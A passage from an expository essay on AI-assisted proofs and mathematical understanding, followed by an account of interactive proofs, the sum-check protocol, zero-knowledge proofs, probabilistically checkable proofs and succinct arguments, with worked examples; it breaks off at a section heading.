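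Mathematicians have also changed what they expect of a computer-assisted proof. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) list new habits such as publishing code that others can run, stating computed results as separate lemmas, and supplying extra data for spot checks. They think these habits have moved mathematics towards the natural sciences, where both theory and well-designed experiments count as evidence. Tymoczko would have agreed, though few mathematicians seem to have become less sure of the four colour theorem as a result.

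### Is an unread proof a proof?

Mathematicians can be certain of a theorem for decades and still want to understand it better. Soon after helping produce the 1997 proof, Robin Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood." William Thurston thought mathematicians should judge their work by whether it helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not by how many theorems they prove.

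Tao says this matters more now because AI can give mathematicians a solution without everything else they value. In the past, solving a hard problem usually meant inventing a technique, which other people then learned, taught and wrote textbooks about, so solving problems was a good proxy for the rest. Tao divides the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. In the last stage, the theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof." AI has sped up the early stages most, so he expects unfinished work to pile up at each later stage.

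Better writing by AI would not remove the backlog, because a proof can also be so smooth that it hides its difficult parts. When people write up a hard argument, they tend to show where the difficulty is, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Levent Alpöge, who said that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would not have met this standard on the day he released it.

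De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and put the word "proof" in quotation marks. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because they can understand them, share the ideas in them, and check them, which gives them their own reasons to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word. Nobody understands the AI's seventeen million lines of code, so the code doesn't give anyone insight into the primes.

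The best reply is in Duede's own earlier paper with Davey. If a transparent checker can give people a priori knowledge of a theorem, then people can know the Riemann hypothesis now, and the code has done the main job of a proof. They can run a checker without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, whereas readers of an ordinary paper often have to trust the papers it cites. De Toffoli and Duede could rightly answer that running a program is not the same as grasping a reason. But then the Riemann proof still provides justification without understanding, and calling it a "proof" in quotation marks confuses the two.

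Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, avoid this problem by asking what proofs contribute to mathematics beyond justifying theorems. They argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have this wider value. For example, Alfred Kempe's incorrect proof of the four colour theorem gave mathematicians a method that they still use.

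They also hold that producing correct proofs is not by itself a contribution to mathematics, which seems too strong. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Once they know the hypothesis is true, they can drop the assumption from all of these results, even if they do not understand the proof at all.

The proof may not stay unintelligible either. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into fourteen components and summarises it in three steps. The hard step shows that certain combinations of sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout ranges that start arbitrarily far out. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict this limit, so no such zero exists. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros on the other side of the line. Kernels have separately checked the argument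 from the limit to the Riemann hypothesis, with the limit as an explicit assumption, so someone can study that part without first mastering the rest. This kind of summary is far from an expert-level talk, but it gives mathematicians somewhere to start.

### What understanding adds to a certificate

According to an essay in Boston Review, philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is. Some identify it with reconstructing the plan behind a proof, and others with having the abilities needed to reason successfully. The second account is more useful here because understanding a proof enables people to do several things that a kernel's verdict does not.

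Someone who understands a theorem can notice that its formal statement is wrong. DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The definition of "prime" was faulty because no number satisfied it. The formal theorem was true only because it applied to no numbers, and the kernel could not detect the error. Anyone who knows what the theorem is for would want to try it on 3 and 5, and would find the mistake at once.

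Experienced readers often sense that an argument is wrong before they can find the error, which Klowden and Tao compare to noticing a bad smell. They worry that AI systems trained only for formal correctness will produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check and give readers nothing to react to. This sense is unreliable, as the long acceptance of Kempe's proof shows, but it can catch a wrong statement, which a kernel cannot do.

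People who understand a proof can also use its methods elsewhere. In 1964 Paul Cohen proved a theorem in set theory with a technique called forcing, which was so unfamiliar that hardly anyone understood it. As De Millo and colleagues recount, other mathematicians reinterpreted it in algebraic terms, connected it to more familiar ideas and generalised it, and by 1979 graduate students were learning it routinely. If a machine had merely confirmed that Cohen's theorem was correct, mathematicians would not have gained the technique. The same concern arises within formal mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a report, co-written by the mathematician Maryna Viazovska, that distinguishes code that a kernel accepts from code that people can read, maintain and reuse.

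Finally, people who understand a proof can see where the result might stop holding. Someone who knows only that four colours are enough on a flat map can't tell whether they are enough on the surface of a doughnut. Someone who knows the proof will look at Euler's formula, which on a doughnut becomes V − E + F = 0. If the edges divide the surface into triangles, 3F = 2E as before, so

2E = 6V.

The average degree is now exactly six, so there may be no vertex with five neighbours or fewer from which to start Kempe's argument. Discharging fails too, because the charges add up to 0 instead of 12, so every vertex can end with a charge of zero or less without contradiction.

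A proof assistant can help with this kind of exploration, because a user can change an assumption, run the proof again and see which steps fail. Klowden and Tao expect AI to make such experiments much easier. A failed step shows only that this particular proof does not work on a doughnut. Showing that the theorem itself is false there requires a map that needs more than four colours, such as one with seven countries that each border the other six.

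## How can a weak verifier check a claim by questioning a stronger prover?

When a kernel accepts a proof, a machine has checked every line, even if no person has. In an interactive proof, the verifier never sees most of the reasoning. It asks questions the prover could not have predicted and accepts or rejects the claim based on the answers.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and, independently, László Babai introduced interactive proofs in 1985. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* compared an ordinary proof to one written in a book, whose author has to answer every possible question in advance, and an interactive proof to one explained in class, where students can interrupt at the crucial points. Babai described a game between Arthur, who can toss coins but has only ordinary computing power, and Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power whom Arthur has no reason to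 trust.

In both versions the verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length, such as its square or cube. The prover has no such limit. *SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the usual definition, which requires completeness of at least 2/3 and a soundness error of at most 1/3. Those numbers are arbitrary, because the verifier can run the whole protocol many times and go with the majority, which quickly makes both kinds of mistake as rare as anyone likes.

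Interaction adds nothing unless the verifier tosses coins. Without them, the prover could work out every question beforehand and write down the entire conversation, which the verifier could then read like any other certificate. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson make this point in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*.

### Telling two graphs apart

Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours, but they are not isomorphic because only the hexagon is in one piece. The difference can be much harder to find in larger graphs.

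A relabelling that turns one graph into another is a certificate that the two are isomorphic. Proving that they are not isomorphic means showing that every relabelling fails, and for graphs with 50 vertices the number of relabellings has 65 digits. There are much faster methods than trying them all, but the number of steps taken by the algorithm in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026) still outgrows every fixed power of n, the number of vertices, though only slowly. Goldreich and his colleagues found an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic when nobody knew a short certificate for such claims.

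The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its vertices at random, and sends the shuffled graph to the prover. The prover must then say which of the two graphs it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can always work out which one.

If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of the first graph is also a shuffled copy of the second. Every possible copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the copy contains no information about the coin. The prover can only guess, however much computing power it has, and is right with probability 1/2. The verifier uses a new coin and a new shuffle in each round, so the probability of surviving 20 rounds is

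(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is below one in a million. This is the test with the two pens again, except that the verifier is now short of computing power instead of colour vision.

This version works only if the verifier keeps the coins secret. According to MIT lecture notes on the protocol, a prover who could see the coins would know how the verifier had made the graph and could report it. Babai's Merlin sees every coin that Arthur tosses. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that Arthur can still check just as much as a verifier with secret coins, although he may need a different protocol.

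EPFL's *Computational Complexity* lecture notes turn the question of whether two graphs are isomorphic into one about the size of a set. Suppose both graphs have n vertices and, for simplicity, no symmetries, so that each has n! relabelled copies. The set contains all the copies of both graphs. It has n! members if the graphs are isomorphic, because their copies coincide, and twice as many if they are not. The verifier openly picks a random rule that selects a small fraction of all possible graphs. The prover must then produce a member of the set that the rule selects, along with the relabelling that shows it belongs there. A prover with twice as many graphs to choose from succeeds about twice as often, and over many repetitions the verifier can tell the difference. Knowing the rule doesn't help the prover, because the prover cannot make the set larger.

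### The sum-check protocol

The graph protocol relies on the fact that shuffling a graph hides where the copy came from. The sum-check protocol works for a far wider range of claims. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over an enormous number of inputs while evaluating the polynomial at only one point.

A small example shows every step. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The polynomial is

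g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1,

and the claim concerns the sum of its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. These are g(0, 0) = 1, g(0, 1) = 1, g(1, 0) = 3 and g(1, 1) = 4, so the true total is 9. A verifier could obviously add four numbers, but with 100 variables there would be more than 10³⁰ of them.

An honest prover claims 9, and the protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover adds up over y only, leaving x open. Since g(X, 0) = 2X + 1 and g(X, 1) = 3X + 1, it sends 5X + 2.
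2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and works out 5 × 10 + 2 = 52.
3. The prover now has to justify 52, which should be the sum of g(10, y) over the two values of y. It sends g(10, Y), which is 10Y + 21.
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 again, gets 21 and 31, and confirms that they add up to 52. It picks another random number, say 7, and works out 10 × 7 + 21 = 91.
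5. No variables are left, so the verifier computes g(10, 7) itself. This is 70 + 20 + 1 = 91, which matches, and the verifier accepts.

Each round replaces a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum half as long, and the last claim is about a single value.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 10. It cannot send 5X + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 9 and the verifier would reject. So it sends 6X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 8. The verifier picks 10 and gets 62. The prover then needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 62, so it sends 10Y + 26, which gives 26 and 36. The verifier picks 7 and gets 96. But g(10, 7) is 91, so the verifier rejects.

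The prover passed every check except the last. It had to support its first false claim with more false claims, until one was about something the verifier could calculate.

### How often a false total survives

A cheating prover can still succeed by luck. In the first round, the false polynomial 6X + 2 and the true one, 5X + 2, both equal 2 at X = 0. If the verifier had picked 0, the prover could have answered honestly from then on, and the verifier would have accepted the false total of 10.

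Two different polynomials of degree 1 can agree at no more than one value. Their difference has the form aX + b, with a and b not both zero, and because 101 is prime, that difference is zero modulo 101 for at most one X. So whatever false polynomial the prover sends in the first round, the verifier has at most a 1/101 chance of picking a number where it agrees with the true one. Otherwise the prover starts the second round with a false claim, and the same reasoning applies. The prover in the example chose badly, since 10Y + 26 never agrees with the true 10Y + 21. With 20Y + 21, whose values at 0 and 1 also add up to 62, it would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked 0.

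The prover therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of escaping in each of two rounds, and the soundness error is at most

2/101,

or just under 2 per cent. Running the protocol five times with new random numbers reduces this to about three in a billion.

The general argument is the same. Suppose g has m variables, no variable has an exponent above d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d values, so a false claim becomes a true one in any given round with probability at most d/p. Over m rounds the soundness error is at most

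md/p.

With 100 variables, a degree of 3 and a prime of about 128 binary digits, this is less than one in 10³⁶. The verifier exchanges 100 pairs of short messages with the prover and evaluates g once. Adding up all the terms directly, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years.

The method works because the verifier asks about values such as 10 and 7, which have no meaning in the original question. A prover can lie about the total by misstating only one of four values. But when the values must fit low-degree polynomials, changing one point forces changes at almost every other point, so a check at a random point is very likely to expose the lie.

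### From sums to everything a computer can decide in limited memory

Sums of polynomials matter because many other claims turn into them. Take Heule, Kullmann and Marek's claim that every red and blue colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 leaves some triple with a² + b² = c² in one colour. Write 1 for red and 0 for blue. If u, v and w are the colours of the three numbers in a triple, the expression

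1 − uvw − (1 − u)(1 − v)(1 − w)

is 0 when all three colours are the same and 1 otherwise. Multiply these expressions for all the triples, and the product is 1 for a successful colouring and 0 for any other. Its sum over all colourings counts the successful ones, so the claim is that the sum is 0. To stop a large count from turning into 0 by accident, the verifier can use a prime with 2,357 digits, which is more than the number of colourings.

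A laptop could do the verifier's part, with 7,825 rounds and one final evaluation, instead of reading a 200-terabyte proof. But nobody knows how to do the prover's part. The three researchers' program could skip huge numbers of colourings once it had shown that they failed. That isn't enough for the prover in the sum-check protocol, which has to calculate exact sums at values such as 10 that don't represent either colour.

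In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992), Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan wrote that most computer scientists had thought interaction added little to ordinary certificates, and in particular that the hardest claims of the form "no solution exists" had no interactive proofs. They showed otherwise, using a quantity called the permanent. If each of N boys knows some of N girls, the permanent of the table of who knows whom is the number of ways to pair everyone off with an acquaintance. A permanent can be calculated from N smaller ones. The verifier asks the prover for those, then combines the answers two at a time into a single claim about a random mixture of the two tables. As in sum-check, a false answer almost always leads to another false claim, and the tables shrink until there is only one entry, which the verifier can check directly. Many counting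 problems reduce to permanents, so the method works for them too, and for every "no solution exists" claim whose solutions would be easy to check.

Adi Shamir extended it to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, with no limit on time. These calculations can be extremely long, because even 300 bits of memory can pass through about 10⁹⁰ different states.

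A typical problem of this kind is whether the first player can force a win in a game that ends after a limited number of moves. This means that the first player has a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on until the first player wins. Suppose each move is a choice between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the first player can force a win after the choice 0, and 0 if not, and define b in the same way for the choice 1. On the opponent's turn, both choices must lead to a win for the first player, so the position has the value ab. On the first player's turn, one is enough, so the value is a + b − ab. Applying these formulas from the end of the game back to the start gives one long calculation, and the prover claims that its result is 1.

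Each step can double the degree of the polynomials, though, and after 100 moves the prover's messages would be too long for the verifier to read. Shamir kept the degrees low by adding dummy variables. Alexander Shen later simplified this by replacing x² with x wherever it appears. The polynomial's value stays the same when x is 0 or 1, the only values that matter to the game, and the prover justifies each replacement in an extra round.

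Every problem in PSPACE can take the form of such a game, so every true claim about one has an interactive proof. The converse is easier to prove. Given enough time, a computer can go through every conversation a prover and verifier could have, reusing the same memory, and work out how often the best possible prover would succeed. Interactive proofs therefore cannot go beyond PSPACE. This theorem, usually written IP = PSPACE, means that a verifier with little time and access to random coin flips can check exactly those claims that a computer with limited memory could settle in unlimited time.

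The theorem does not prove that the verifier needs any help. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains problems no fast algorithm can solve, but nobody has proved it. P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every claim with a short certificate is also easy to decide, is open too. The day after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of them brought an answer to P versus NP any closer.

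The theorem also assumes a prover with unlimited power, but real provers have limited time. According to MIT's notes, Shamir's prover may need exponentially more time than the calculation it is proving. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to build a protocol for "muggles", in which the prover's work stays within a fixed power of the size of the original calculation. The verifier saves the most work when the calculation splits into many parts that can run at the same time.

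### What the verifier learns

After the honest run, the verifier has very good reason to believe that the sum is 9. It has also received 5X + 2 and 10Y + 21, which describe partial sums but do not show how the prover found them. With 100 variables, the prover would send the same messages whether it had used a shortcut or spent years adding up terms.

These grounds differ from a good track record, which was the only reason listeners had to trust Tyler Burge's genius. A verifier who uses sum-check can rely on the 2/101 bound even if it has never met the prover before and knows that the prover has lied to everyone else. The verifier can also survey the argument for that bound, which takes less than a page. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff observe in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the journal version of their paper, that the verifier need not trust the prover or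 know what program it runs, as long as the verifier's own coins are random.

The verifier learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance, because a prover can fail to make its case for a true claim. In one example in MIT's notes, the prover starts with a true total, then sends a wrong polynomial in the second round, and the verifier rejects. The prover in the graph protocol might fail because the graphs are isomorphic or because it isn't capable enough to tell them apart.

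The answers also serve as evidence mainly for the verifier who asked the questions. If the verifier shows a colleague the record of 20 correct answers about shuffled graphs, the colleague cannot tell whether the verifier chose the graphs at random or agreed on them with the prover beforehand. The colleague could recheck a certificate or a formal proof, but with this record has to trust that the verifier's choices were random. So a verifier who tells others that the claim is true is vouching for their own conduct as well as for the mathematics. Others can repeat the protocol with their own random choices if the prover is still willing to answer. In protocols with public coins, a group can also agree on a source of randomness that none of them controls and watch together. Cryptographers often replace the random choices with a calculation, so that the prover can publish a single short proof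 for everyone.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In some interactive proofs, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called these zero-knowledge proofs and illustrated the idea with a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could invent conversations just like real ones with the officer, calling would be pointless. Similarly, a proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier, once told that the claim is true, could have produced an equally realistic record of the conversation without the prover.

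Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave such a proof that two graphs *are* isomorphic. The prover knows a secret relabelling that turns one into the other. In each round, it shuffles the labels of the first graph at random and sends the result. The verifier picks one of the two original graphs by coin toss and asks for a relabelling that turns it into the shuffled graph. A prover who knows the secret can always answer. If the original graphs are not isomorphic, no graph the prover sends can match both, so it fails each round with probability at least 1/2, and 20 rounds again bring the soundness error below one in a million.

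The verifier could have forged the whole record by tossing the coin first, shuffling whichever graph the coin selected, and writing down the messages as if the shuffled graph had come first. A forged record looks exactly like a real one, so the real one cannot contain any clue to the secret. The real conversation still convinces the verifier because the prover had to commit to a shuffled graph before the coin toss.

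The earlier protocol for telling graphs apart does not have this property if the verifier cheats. Suppose the verifier has a third graph and knows that it matches one of the two, but not which one. It could send that graph to the prover and learn the answer. Goldwasser and her colleagues found the same weakness in their first example, which was about whether one number is a square modulo another. The verifier was supposed to send numbers it had made in a particular way, but it could send 42 instead and learn whether 42 was a square modulo the second number. In both cases a more careful protocol prevents this.

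Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson then showed that if secure encryption is possible, every claim with a short certificate has a zero-knowledge proof. This includes the claim to have a formal proof of a theorem, if the proof is short enough for the prover and verifier to handle. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) described how a mathematician could convince others that a theorem is true, and that they have a proof, without revealing anything about the proof. In principle, Levent Alpöge could have done this with the Riemann hypothesis instead of releasing 17 million lines. People could then have known that the hypothesis was true, but nobody else could have studied or shortened the proof.

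### What the protocols take for granted

The claim has to be exact. In the example, the claim was that a particular polynomial has a particular sum modulo 101, and an almost correct total would still have been false. Computers often round their results, so an honest prover working with rounded numbers could fail the ordinary checks. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, describes a version in which each check allows a small discrepancy. Its guarantee depends on the size of the original error relative to that allowance, so a very small error may pass.

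People still have to check that the polynomial matches the question, just as they do with a formal statement in Lean. If someone left out a triple in the colouring problem, the protocol would correctly check the wrong sum.

The coins have to be unpredictable too. Suppose the prover who claims a total of 10 knows in advance that the verifier's first number will be 10. It can send

90X + 61.

Modulo 101, the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 are 61 and 50, which add up to 10 as required. At X = 10 its value is 52, the same as the true polynomial's. The prover can then send the honest 10Y + 21 and pass every remaining check, whatever the verifier picks next. Predicting one number is therefore enough to make a false total pass with certainty, so the 2/101 bound no longer holds. Anyone who vouches for the result of an interactive proof needs to know where the random numbers came from, and that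 the prover could not see each one before sending the polynomial it tests.

The last assumption is that the verifier can do the final check alone. Here it could, because it had a formula for g and could put in any numbers. If it had instead asked the cheating prover for g(10, 7), the prover would have answered 96. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that the classical results all assume a calculation with an exact mathematical description, and a human judge who can answer yes or no about real cases has no answer for a case numbered 10.

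## How can reading a few places in a proof be enough?

An interactive proof needs a prover who is available to answer questions. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, replaces the answers with a text that the prover writes once. The verifier chooses a few places in the text at random, reads only those, and accepts or rejects. If the claim is false, the verifier must have a fixed chance of rejecting, whatever the prover wrote.

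The PCP theorem guarantees that every true claim with a certificate a computer can check in polynomial time also has a second certificate, which a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits. The second certificate's length is at most a fixed power of the first's, and the number of bits read is the same for a one-page proof as for one of 17 million lines. Two 1992 papers together proved the theorem, one by Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra and one by Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy. Sudan (2009), in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, reports that Johan Håstad later reduced the number of bits read to three, enough to expose a false claim almost half the time. Repeating the check twenty times means reading sixty bits and brings the soundness error to about one in a million.

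The PCP theorem covers formal proofs, because the certificate for the claim "this statement has a formal proof of at most a billion symbols" is the proof itself. Moshkovitz writes in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem* that nobody who has ever written or checked a proof would think such a result possible.

### One wrong line in a million

With ordinary proofs, that disbelief is justified. Suppose a proof has a million lines and exactly one is wrong. A reader who checks 1,000 lines at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. For an even chance, the reader has to check half a million lines. To bring the chance of missing it down to one in a million, the reader has to check every line but one.

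A single wrong line can be enough to prove something false. Trick proofs that 1 = 2 usually contain one division by zero among otherwise correct steps, and a reader who checks only a few lines could miss it. The referees of the Kepler proof had the same difficulty with their spot checks.

Breaking the proof into smaller steps doesn't help a verifier who reads only a few places. Sudan describes a standard way to rewrite any formal proof as a string of bits that must meet a long list of conditions, each involving only three bits. Anyone who finds a mistake can then point to three bits as evidence. But a false proof may violate only one condition out of n, so a verifier who checks one at random finds the mistake with probability 1/n. A PCP therefore has to ensure that a false proof contains many mistakes, each detectable from a few bits.

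### Spreading a flaw over the whole text

Error-correcting codes make this possible. Engineers use them to protect messages against noise, adding so much redundancy that the encoded versions of two different messages differ in a large share of their places.

The three-bit message 101 can be encoded as a table with one entry for every way of selecting some of its three positions. An entry is 0 if the message has an even number of 1s in the selected positions, and 1 if it has an odd number. For example, the label 110 selects the first and second positions, where the message has one 1, so the entry is 1. The table below shows all the entries, followed by a copy with the last entry altered.

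| Selection | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct table for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last entry altered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The message 100 has the table 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, which differs from the correct table for 101 in four of the eight places. The tables for any two different messages of the same length differ in exactly half their places, so a prover who changes even one bit of the message has to rewrite half the table.

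The prover might also write a table that doesn't belong to any message. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld invented the linearity test, which checks for this by reading only three entries. The verifier picks two selections at random and forms a third from the positions that are in exactly one of them. In a correct table, the entries for the first two selections add up to the entry for the third, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, because positions in both selections are counted twice and cancel out.

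Suppose the verifier picks 110 and 011. Both entries are 1, so they add up to 0. The combined selection is 101, whose entry is also 0, so the table passes. The correct table passes for every pair.

In the altered table, the verifier might pick 111 and 110. Both entries are 1, so they add up to 0, but the entry for the combined selection, 001, is 1, and the verifier rejects. If the verifier picks 110 and 011 again, the altered table passes because the verifier doesn't read the altered entry. The table fails the test when exactly one of the three places read is the altered one. That place can be the first, the second or the combined selection, with six pairs in each case, so 18 of the 64 possible pairs expose the change.

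One test therefore accepts the altered table with probability 46/64, or about 72 per cent, and k independent tests all accept it with probability

(46/64)ᵏ.

For 20 tests this is about 1 in 740, and for 42 it is less than one in a million.

In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved a general bound: if a prover would have to change a fraction δ of a table's entries to make it correct, a single test rejects the table with probability at least δ. In the example δ is 1/8, and the test does better than the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the table's size, so the verifier needs no more tests for a table with a trillion entries than for one with eight.

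If only one entry in a million is wrong, the test will usually miss it, but MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the linearity test explain how the verifier can get around such errors. To find the correct entry for 111 in the altered table, the verifier picks a random selection, such as 100, and combines it with 111 to get 011. It then reads the entries for 100 and 011 instead of the entry for 111. Both are 1, and they add up to 0, the correct entry for 111. Six of the eight possible choices give the right answer, and with one wrong entry in a million, nearly all choices would. So a prover gains almost nothing by altering a few entries, and the test is likely to catch a prover who alters many.

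The linearity test shows only that the table is close to the table of some message, so the verifier must also check that the message is a proof of the claim. These tables are also much too long, since a 300-bit message would need about 10⁹⁰ entries. The original proof of the PCP theorem therefore relies mainly on low-degree polynomials, as sum-check does. Moshkovitz explains that the prover treats the bits of the ordinary proof as values of such a polynomial, writes out its values at many other points, and adds tables of the partial sums that a sum-check prover would have sent. The verifier then needs only a few values from each table. To reduce the number of values further, the prover encodes a proof that this smaller check would succeed, and repeats the process until the number of places the verifier reads is constant.

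In 2005 Irit Dinur found another proof, in which the flaw spreads gradually. It starts from the claim that someone can colour the vertices of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. If the claim is false, every colouring has at least one bad edge, but perhaps only one in a million. Dinur showed how to turn the graph into a larger one in which the share of bad edges is at least twice as high, up to a fixed limit. The new graph has more general rules about which colours may be neighbours, and it is larger only by a constant factor. Twenty doublings multiply the share by about a million, so even one bad edge in a million grows to the limit within twenty rounds. A verifier who checks edges at random then soon finds a bad one.

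### What the verifier has to insist on

The prover has to rewrite the proof, because the verifier couldn't do it without going through the whole proof. Sampling lines from the Lean files in Levent Alpöge's release doesn't give the same guarantee, because there could be only one bad line and the sample could miss it. The encoded proofs were also extremely long at first. Sudan optimistically estimates that Håstad's version expands an ordinary proof of n symbols to about n to the power of a million. For a proof of ten symbols, that is a 1 followed by a million zeros. By 2009 the best constructions multiplied the length only by a power of its logarithm, though the verifier had to read more bits.

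The prover also has to fix the text before the verifier chooses where to look. A prover who hears the linearity test's three questions first can always pass by answering 0, 0 and 0, without having written any table.

The claim also has to be formal and exact, as with Lean and sum-check. Acceptance is evidence that the formal statement has a proof, but the prover's original argument may still contain mistakes, since the test can overlook small faults in the text.

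### One reliable PC and a herd of supercomputers

A year before the PCP theorem, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) suggested a practical use for such proofs in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*. They began with proofs too large for one person to check, including those of the four colour theorem and the classification of the finite simple groups, which then ran to an estimated 15,000 pages. They saw these as special cases of the more general problem of confirming that a huge computation produced the output on a tape. Repeating the computation is not enough, because it would repeat any systematic error.

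They proposed that the machine doing a computation should also turn its record of the work into a "transparent proof", which is only slightly longer than the record. The time needed to check this proof grows with a power of the logarithm of its length. Logarithms grow so slowly that, as they pointed out, the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300. They wrote that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers run unreliable software on untested hardware. People would need to trust only the checker, which is small enough to examine thoroughly. The same is true of a proof assistant's kernel, but the kernel checks every step of a proof.

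Because the checker reads so little, Babai and colleagues required the prover to put the claim into an error-correcting code. Otherwise the prover could change one symbol of a long claim and supply a perfect proof of the wrong statement, and the checker would probably not notice. This matters most in computing, where the claim may include enormous inputs and outputs. They also considered a supercomputer running a program that calculates entries of the proof on request instead of writing it all out. Such a program could cheat by adapting each answer to the earlier questions. They proposed running a second copy separately, asking it one of the same questions, chosen at random, and rejecting if the answers differ. Repeating this makes the checker likely to catch the cheating.

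Mathematicians have not needed this method to check proofs. In a comment on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Lance Fortnow helps write, a reader who teaches the PCP theorem said that Lean had made it obsolete for proofs. The Riemann hypothesis supports the comment, since the verified checker con-leche checked the entire exported proof in only a few minutes. Encoding that proof as a PCP would have added work and saved very little. Sampling is worthwhile when a full check takes a lot of computation, when thousands of people want to check the same result, or when the prover wants to keep part of the data secret.

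### Short proofs that rely on cryptography

A client who rents a distant computer doesn't want to store a huge encoded proof, but the prover still has to fix the text in advance. Joe Kilian found a solution in 1992, using a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. In a good hash function, nobody can find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The method works like this:

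1. The prover writes the encoded proof, hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, hashes those fingerprints in pairs, and continues until only one is left. It sends this last fingerprint to the verifier.
2. The verifier picks a few places at random.
3. The prover sends the entries at those places, together with the fingerprints needed to connect each one to the last.
4. The verifier recalculates the connections and checks that they lead to the fingerprint it received in step 1. It then tests the entries as it would in an ordinary PCP.

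If the encoded proof has a trillion entries, connecting one of them to the last fingerprint takes only about 40 steps. To change an entry after seeing the question, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

Silvio Micali then removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages, using a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had introduced in 1986. The prover hashes its own first message and uses the output in place of the verifier's coin tosses. Since the prover can't predict the output, it can't easily choose a text to suit the questions. It can then publish its messages as one short proof that anybody can check. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali concluded that every computation has "a short certificate vouching for its correctness".

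These short proofs, known as succinct arguments, have a weaker kind of soundness. In the sum-check protocol and in a PCP, the bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. With a succinct argument, convincing proofs of false claims exist, and the verifier relies on nobody having enough computing power to find one. Nobody has proved that a suitable hash function exists, and proving it would also show that P and NP are different. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum avoided such assumptions in their protocol for delegating computations, but it requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages.

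When there is no live verifier, a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a false proof is far too large. A cheating prover who faces a live verifier gets one attempt, and the verifier sees any failure. A prover working alone can change some detail of a false proof, hash it again to get new questions, and repeat this in private until the proof passes. At a billion attempts a second, this would take about a thousandth of a second. Designers therefore aim for a chance such as 1 in 2¹²⁸, which at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

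*Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) traces the idea from the 1991 proposal to nearly practical systems. Blockchains, which are shared financial records kept by many computers, now use succinct arguments so that each computer can confirm a batch of transactions without repeating all the calculations. Many of these systems use newer encodings than those described here, and some are also zero-knowledge.

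### Two ways these systems have failed

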